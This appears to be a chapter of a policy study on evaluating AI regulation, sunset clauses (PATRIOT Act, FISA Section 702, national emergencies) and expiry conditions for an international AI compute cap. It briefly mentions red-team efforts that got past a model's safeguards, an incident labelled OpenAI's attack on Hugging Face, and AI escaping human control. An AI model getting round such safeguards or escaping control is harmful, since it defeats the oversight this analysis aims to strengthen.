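Neither court in the Pentagon case could say whether removing Claude would make military operations safer. That would take an evaluation planned before the policy began.

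The policy needs a stated aim that it could fail to achieve, such as halving serious security incidents within three years without delaying the average release by more than 30 days. "Make AI safer" is too vague. The evaluator must also choose the measures in advance. Even if the policy did nothing, an evaluator who could pick from 20 unrelated measures afterwards would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed the usual test of statistical significance.

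Evaluators also need to compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents fall from 40 a year to 30 at regulated companies and from 40 to 28 at unregulated ones. The fall at regulated companies is then not evidence that the policy worked. This comparison is harder under a central authority, which may regulate every company. The authority could introduce a rule at some companies first, or an evaluator could compare models just above a compute threshold with those just below it. The second method would fail if developers kept their riskiest models slightly under the threshold.

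The evaluator should not work for the people who made the policy, because officials whose careers depend on a policy are unlikely to look hard for signs that it failed. The evaluator should also have the right to see the data and publish the results.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Studies of environmental and workplace rules show how useful it is to check forecasts afterwards. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared cost forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them American. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of the later figure. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. The other forecasts were accurate or impossible to judge.

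The rules cost less in total than forecast because they removed less pollution than regulators had expected. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often right, and were too low about as often as too high. If a rule removes 60 tonnes at $10 each instead of the expected 100, it costs $600 instead of $1,000, but the air is also dirtier than planned. An AI licensing system could likewise cost less than expected because companies complied only on paper.

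Rules that let companies choose how to cut pollution consistently had lower unit costs than forecast. American power companies, for example, cut sulphur dioxide emissions far more cheaply than officials expected, partly by switching to low-sulphur coal. This supports Hadfield's proposal to set AI developers a result to achieve rather than a method to follow, provided that someone can measure the result.

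Two later reviews also covered benefits. In 2005 the White House budget office examined 47 rules and found that regulators had been too optimistic about the ratio of benefits to costs for 22, too pessimistic for 14 and accurate for 11. Harrington extended the comparison to 61 rules in 2006 and found 21 forecasts too optimistic, 24 too pessimistic and 16 accurate. The bias in favour of regulation that the first review suggests almost disappears in the second.

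None of these samples was random, because researchers could study only rules for which someone had collected later data. The samples are therefore better evidence that forecasts are often wrong than that they tend to be too high or too low. Only about a quarter of the forecasts in Harrington's larger sample were accurate, even though the rules in it mostly concerned pollution and injuries that people can count. Forecasts about AI are unlikely to be more reliable.

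### The evaluations in the AI Act

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the law at set intervals. Every year, the Commission must check whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. By August 2028, it must examine whether the AI Office has enough powers and staff, and whether the system of supervision needs strengthening. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the full law, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. In 2031, it must also assess how enforcement has gone.

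These dates are useful because officials can't postpone a review that might embarrass them. But the Commission would be evaluating a law that it proposed and partly enforces. Under Article 112, it must look at the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the number of companies entering the market. The article doesn't set a target for reducing harm or require a comparison with what would have happened without the law. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of some evaluations, but the board is part of the Commission. A mistake in the rules for frontier models could also affect many generations of models before the Commission found it in a full evaluation.

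### Disasters that did not happen

Policies meant to prevent something that has never happened are the hardest to evaluate. As with private regulators, a clean record is weak evidence of success. If an evaluator thinks a law is equally likely to halve a 1 per cent yearly chance of an AI catastrophe or to do nothing, five years without one should raise their confidence that the law works only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Supporters and critics could still disagree about whether the law had prevented a catastrophe or the danger had been imaginary.

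The year 2000 computer bug led to a similar argument. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the date, and very little went wrong. Some countries that spent far less also had few problems, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. But those countries often used the same software as others, so they may have benefited from repairs paid for elsewhere.

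Evaluators can learn more from near misses. American nuclear regulators estimate how close each serious fault came to damaging a reactor's core. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, and regulators later put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand. An evaluator could study OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in the same way, by asking which safeguards failed and what a more capable model might have done. The estimates would be much rougher, because engineers understand reactors far better than they understand frontier models. Reported incidents could also rise because developers had become more honest, so an evaluator would need to check how many went unreported.

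A more direct method is to test the authority itself. In 2015 undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials could learn from this that the screening was poor, without waiting for a hijacking. An independent evaluator could similarly have a developer hide a known dangerous ability in a model, under secure conditions, and check whether the authority's testers found it. The evaluator could also submit harmless models that looked alarming, to see how often the authority would block something useful.

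## Sunset clauses and conditions for ending a power

An evaluator can show that a policy has failed, but the policy continues until someone with the authority to end it does. Officials seldom volunteer to give up a power. A sunset clause deals with this by ending a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it.

### How an expiry date changes the vote

A sunset clause ends a power unless its supporters can gather the votes to renew it, so its opponents no longer need the votes to repeal it. The same legislators with the same opinions can therefore let an expiring power lapse but leave a permanent one in place.

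An American law that lets an official block AI models might have the support of the president and 45 per cent of each chamber of Congress, which is 196 of the 435 House members and 45 of the 100 senators.

If the law is permanent, its opponents have to pass a repeal. They have a House majority, but 41 senators can normally block a bill, and the president would veto one that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. The opponents have 239 and 55, so the law stays in force.

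If the law has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a new bill to keep it. They need 218 votes in the House and usually 60 in the Senate, which leaves them 22 and 15 votes short. The president's veto cannot help them, because the law expires without a repeal bill to veto.

| Support in each chamber, with the president in favour | Permanent power | Expiring power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ends, because opponents can override the veto | Ends |
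| 45% | Survives | Ends |
| 55% | Survives | Usually ends, because a minority of senators can block renewal |
| 65% | Survives | Survives |

A president who opposed the power could veto its renewal, and its supporters would then need two-thirds of both chambers to keep it.

An expiry date only changes what happens when legislators can't agree on whether to keep a power, which then lapses instead of continuing. It doesn't make them any better at judging whether the power is useful, so it is most attractive where keeping a bad power would do more harm than losing a good one.

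### Choices in the design

A short term gives legislators frequent chances to correct a mistake, and AI changes so quickly that a five-year-old rule may be badly out of date. But if serious incidents are rare, a one-year term would bring a vote before anyone had learned much. Legislators who face the same vote every year may also stop paying attention to it.

Who renews a power matters a great deal, because a legislature has to find a majority, while an official who can renew his own power only has to sign a notice.

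A law can require an evaluation before legislators vote on whether to renew a power. This helps only if the evaluation arrives early enough for legislators to use it, and if someone other than the officials under review writes it.

Legislators also need to be able to renew part of a law. An AI law might combine a duty to report incidents with a power to block releases. If the two expire together and Congress can only renew both or neither, members who distrust the blocking power may renew it anyway to keep the reports, or let both lapse.

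Finally, the law has to specify what happens to orders already in force when the power expires. If bans on models ended the same day, a developer could publish a banned model's weights the next morning, and Congress could not undo that by renewing the law a week later. If the bans lasted forever, the power would in effect continue after it had expired. One compromise is to let each existing order run for a further fixed period, such as six months.

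### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records.

Congress then extended these powers several times between 2009 and 2011, once for only three months. Most members voted without knowing how the government was using the powers. Since 2006 the surveillance court had secretly allowed the NSA to use the business-records power to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on the government's classified description of the programme to other members.

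The expiry date became much more useful after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection programme in 2013. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The powers were due to expire in June 2015, so supporters of surveillance needed a new law to keep them, and the law that passed banned bulk collection. Without the deadline, they could have blocked any reform.

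The remaining powers lapsed in March 2020, after the House had passed a renewal but the Senate had not. The Senate passed a different version in May, but the effort ended after President Trump threatened a veto. The government could still use the lapsed powers in investigations that had begun before they lapsed.

The record is mixed. Most of the temporary powers became permanent at the first serious opportunity, and the later deadlines did little good while the programme was secret. A secret framework for reviewing AI models would weaken a sunset clause in the same way, because legislators can't sensibly decide whether to renew something they know little about.

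### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) notes that at each renewal members of both parties pushed for stronger privacy protections. Many wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans. This proposal failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

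The 2024 renewal made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), which adds that supporters and critics disagree about what the resulting numbers show. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The threat of expiry may have encouraged the FBI to be more careful, though much of the fall probably came from changes the FBI made before the 2024 law.

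In January 2026 testimony, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter limits, argued that the true number of searches could be much higher because the FBI had failed to track them all. Goitein (2026) also pointed out that the same renewal had greatly widened the range of companies the government could force to help. Because a renewal bill has to pass for the power to continue, legislators can use it to expand the power as well as to restrict it.

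The 2024 law lasted only two years. In April 2026 Congress extended it by ten days, which Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, welcomed as time to fight for a warrant requirement. A further extension ran until 12 June. McDaniel reports that members seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. The House vote failed, and the law expired for the first time, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

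Here, legislators who accepted the power but distrusted the person about to hold it were able to withhold it, which would not have been possible under a permanent law.

However, the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the government can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, it would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025, so most of the collection would presumably end.

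The delay gives Congress nine months to correct a mistake, but it also removes much of the pressure that an expiry date is supposed to create. Two senior Republican senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A deadline puts less pressure on a president who can replace the expired law with an executive order.

In November 2026 supporters of the law were trying to restore it before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because after January it would be "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that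 Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed restoring the law without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include it.

Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill largely defeats the purpose of a sunset clause. An AI law could require a separate vote on renewal, but a later Congress could waive that requirement in the same bill that renewed the power.

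### National emergencies

American presidents can use special powers granted by many laws once they declare a national emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee discovered that four old emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933 to deal with a banking crisis. This led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (Little, History.com).

The US National Emergencies Act ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end it. Originally, a majority of both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make legally binding decisions without presenting them to the president. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency if the president vetoes its resolution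 (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

The holder of the power can therefore renew it alone, despite the sunset clause. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 56 emergencies that presidents declared from 1979 to 2015, and 24 of them were still in force in June 2026. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force, including newer ones.

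Many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress might well approve if it had to vote, so their age doesn't prove they are abuses. The annual deadline also does some good. The 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. But a president can renew an emergency with very little explanation. Diamond notes that in January 2026 Trump extended his "energy emergency" for a year without giving further reasons, while his administration was blocking new wind farms.

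The most direct test of Congress's power to end an emergency came in 2019. Trump had declared one at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund fully. TribLive reported that the House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override the veto, 248 to 181 according to NHPR (2019), fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in office. If the emergency had needed the approval of both chambers to continue, it would have ended within weeks.

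Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution despite his earlier opposition.

Congressional leaders can also prevent a vote. According to Roll Call (2025), the Act requires a committee to report on a resolution to end an emergency within 15 calendar days, with a vote three days later. In 2025 House Republicans passed three resolutions declaring that, for this purpose, the coming days would not count as calendar days. According to Reason (2026), this prevented a House vote on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs until early 2026. In February the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (PBS, 2026) called the vote largely symbolic. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs that month, ruling that the law he had used did not authorise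 them.

A president can use one power to get around the expiry of another, as happened with export controls. The old export-control law had an expiry date and lapsed several times, and from 1983 onwards presidents declared national emergencies to keep the rules in force. The last lapse began in 2001 and continued until 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. Lutnick used that Act against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

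### Texas and the problem of routine renewal

Texas applies sunset clauses to whole agencies. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies come up for renewal on a set date, usually every twelve years, and close unless the legislature votes to keep them. Before the vote, the Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews the agency with help from commission staff and holds public hearings.

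By the commission's count, Texas has abolished more than 90 agencies since then, though other bodies took over some of the work of more than half of them. The commission also credits its reviews with saving about $1 billion. It is judging its own results, but the reviews do seem to have achieved something, mostly by changing agencies rather than closing them. The legislature regularly adopts most of the commission's recommendations.

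The system can also put useful agencies at risk. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to close. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but the bill to keep the board was held up by a dispute over property taxes and which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save it. If an AI safety agency had an expiry date, politicians would be tempted to use its renewal as leverage in the same way, especially if its closure would free large companies from its rules.

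About three dozen American states adopted similar laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and around a dozen later repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being closed. Texas has a better record, probably in large part because its legislators receive a detailed independent report before they vote.

Renewal often becomes routine even for controversial powers. In 1974, after bombings in Birmingham, the British Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law with the words "temporary provisions" in its title. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. A five-year power will last an average of 50 years if legislators renew it nine times out of ten, compared with ten years if they renew it half the time.

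Expiry dates also invite repeated lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. In a 2006 study of such tax breaks, the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued that repeated deadlines help legislators extract campaign contributions from the companies that benefit. AI companies could similarly press for weaker terms each time a safety law came up for renewal. They would have the money and staff to do this every time, while the public might pay attention only after an accident.

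### Guardrails on the control of computing power

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails for controls on computing power, one of which is periodic review. The others are to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, use the controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened, and give every control substantive and procedural safeguards, which limit what officials may do and how they decide.

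Periodic review matters because a fixed limit can gradually cover the small users it was meant to exempt. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was so fast that American export rules treated it as a supercomputer, and the government had to raise the limit. A threshold for AI could likewise reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper.

Better algorithms can also allow dangerous models to fall below the threshold, so a review should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it. The review in the FRONTIER Act cannot do both.

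A review is weaker than a sunset clause because the rule stays in force if officials do nothing. That may be an advantage for a safety limit, since a delay in the legislature would not remove the protection. A review is much less suitable for a broad power to stop models, which officials might prefer never to re-examine.

The guardrails also support one another. An agency that can monitor only very large clusters of AI chips has less opportunity to abuse its power, so an outdated rule does less damage before its next review.

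### How an international limit on AI could end

A treaty adds the difficulty that several governments must agree on when to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for an agreement between NATO's members and China that would cap the compute developers could use to train a model. Finke assumes that some countries would stay outside the agreement and might catch up, and that members could not switch off each other's data centres. Members would keep their promises mainly to protect their reputations.

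Members would loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps. Finke calls a test for when to do this a relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four standards, listed here from most to least important. A condition should be accurate, which means it tracks the real danger even when companies try to manipulate it. It should leave governments enough freedom to change course. It should be verifiable, so that all members can tell whether it has been met. Preferably, it should also resemble terms that have worked in earlier treaties.

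| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

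Preparedness includes both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It comes closest to what people want to know, but it is hard to measure. Members could ask a council of experts whether ending the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might disagree with the answer or care more about other risks. Members could instead give the council a list of specific problems that researchers must solve before the cap ends, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

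A specific test can still be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the members had agreed to relax the cap once a model passed the first test, they would have raised it just before learning that the safeguards did not work.

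A lack of incidents is easier to check, but it is weak evidence about the more powerful systems that a higher cap would allow. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident.

### The five-year proposal

Finke recommends a first term of five years for the agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

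This follows the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer two years before they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops too quickly to be left unrestricted during the research.

A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider get ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require more. If no outsider could realistically catch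 up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

The notice period seems less suitable if the withdrawing country is already a leader in AI. It could prepare in secret, give notice, and start a large training run four months later with data centres it already had. Other members would have little time to persuade it to stay.

None of the eight arrangements Finke surveys has a condition for ending once its purpose is achieved. Most set a term, a procedure for leaving, or both. A condition for relaxing controls on AI would therefore be largely new, and the history is more useful for judging end dates and withdrawal procedures.

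New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear weapons from 2011, had a ten-year term. The two countries extended it once, for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a term of 25 years, after which its members extended it indefinitely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Many members do not accept that its withdrawal was valid, but their objection has made little practical difference.

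These cases suggest that a treaty's formal length matters less than whether its members still want it. A powerful country that is determined to leave can do so even if the treaty is permanent, and members can make a temporary treaty permanent if they find it useful.

### The danger of expiring too early

The main objection to a sunset clause on a safety limit is that the limit may end while the danger remains, and Finke's proposal is open to it. Members who could not agree on conditions for relaxing the cap would still have to agree on the two-year extension to keep it in place. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject both, and the cap would end without any evidence that AI had become safer.

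The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and allowed any member to end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice. When Japan gave notice in 1934, its navy was already designing the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. It started building the ship in 1937, less than a year after the treaty ended. Finke expects AI developers to prepare for expiry in a similar way.

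The end of an AI limit could be more sudden. Suppose a cap of 10^24 operations ended after five years, and developers had kept buying chips in the meantime. One developer might go straight to 10^27, a thousandfold increase. If the computation needed for a given level of capability had also fallen threefold a year, each operation would achieve as much as 243 did when the agreement began. Raising the cap threefold every six months would instead spread the increase over about three and a half years and give members seven chances to stop if a new model behaved dangerously.

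One reply to the objection is to use conditions instead of dates, so that the cap stays until developers meet a safety standard. This avoids an accidental expiry, but it gives great power to whoever decides whether the standard has been met. If the standard is impossible to meet, the cap becomes the indefinite pause that its critics fear. A cap could also have both a date and a condition. The date would force governments to examine the evidence, and the condition would define what evidence they needed to loosen the cap.

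The other reply is to have different expiry rules for emergency powers and for safety limits, because the harm from ending a measure too early, compared with keeping it too long, differs between them. Suppose ending a safety limit too early would do 1,000 units of harm, and keeping it needlessly for another term would do 50. It is then better to keep the limit unless the chance that the danger remains is below about 5 per cent. For an emergency order against one model, needless continuation might also do 50 units of harm, because of the risk of abuse, but early expiry might do only 20, since officials could issue a new order within a day. It is then better to let the order expire unless the chance that the danger remains is above about 71 per cent.

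An emergency order could lapse after a few weeks unless the legislature approved it, and the law could forbid officials to reissue it without new evidence. A published limit on dangerous training runs could stay in force until legislators changed it, with a compulsory evaluation and vote every few years. An order that stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights would need the same protection as that limit, because if it lapsed by mistake and the developer published the weights, nobody could undo the publication.

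This division also makes sense given the risks of abuse, since an official can more easily misuse a broad power to stop any model than a numerical limit that applies to everyone. But a permanent limit can still become entrenched, and the House's trick with the calendar shows leaders can avoid a vote the law requires. Publishing the evaluation would at least make such avoidance harder to hide.

A 14-day limit would have had a modest effect on the events of June 2026. Lutnick's order against Anthropic lasted "until further notice". Under the limit, it would have expired on 26 June, the day he first relaxed it, and he would have needed approval from Congress to keep the remaining restrictions for the last four days. The limit would not have changed the delay to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order. To cover such cases, a law would have to require officials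 to put these requests in writing, and it would have to treat the requests as orders with the same time limit.
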